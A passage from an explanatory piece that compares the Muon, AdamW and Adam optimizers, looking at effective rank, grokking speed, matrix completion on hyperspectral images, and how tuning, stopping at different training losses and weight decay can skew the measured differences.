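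In the matrix experiment, a high effective rank was a sign of failure because the hidden matrix had only three directions. Photographs and text contain many weak patterns, and a new task may depend on any of them. So whether Muon's spread is an advantage depends on the target, as in the experiment with the tail.

Ruan and colleagues used the same hyperparameter search and training budget for each optimizer, which rules out some unfair comparisons. But they report that Muon trains almost twice as fast, so some of its advantage may come from reaching a lower training loss within that budget. Their proof that Muon has a wider margin and a higher effective rank at the same training loss covers only a stylized one-layer classifier.

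### Tuning, training loss and weight decay

How researchers tune the optimizers can change the size of the measured difference between them, or even its direction. Janati and colleagues report that Muon grokked 1.54 times as fast as AdamW. They compared AdamW's fastest stable setting with Muon's fastest setting overall, because no Muon setting was stable. With the fastest successful setting for both, Muon was 1.17 times as fast.

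Singh used gradient descent and Adam to fill in missing entries of hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths for each pixel. On one scene, with each optimizer at its best learning rate, gradient descent's error on the missing entries was 7.6 per cent lower than Adam's, but Adam's was 7.0 per cent lower when the optimizers saw fewer entries. The difference between the matrices they learned was much more consistent. On all four scenes, however small Adam's steps were, its matrix was hundreds to thousands of times further from gradient descent's than two gradient descent runs with different learning rates were from each other at the same training loss.

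Stopping runs at different training losses can create a difference in geometry. In the attention experiment, the change in W_QᵀW_K after 1,500 steps had an effective rank of 17.8 for Muon and 14.2 for scalar-Adam, but Muon's training loss was still higher. When Singh compared the networks at the same loss, Muon's value was 14.3, almost the same as scalar-Adam's, while Adam's stayed at about 17.

In both Muon and AdamW, changing the learning rate also changes how much weight decay shrinks the weights at each step. In Janati and colleagues' selected settings, the hidden matrices shrink by 0.3 per cent per step under both optimizers. With AdamW alone, the embedding and unembedding also shrink by 0.3 per cent, but in the Muon setup they shrink by 0.1 and 0.025 per cent. If the counts of 326 and 5 waves come from these settings, weaker decay could account for some of Muon's extra waves. When Janati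 and colleagues removed the parts of Muon that normalize and equalize the momentum, the count fell to 4, which suggests that the update rule is the main cause. But they recorded invalid loss values in all six runs of that experiment that generalized, so the result isn't conclusive.
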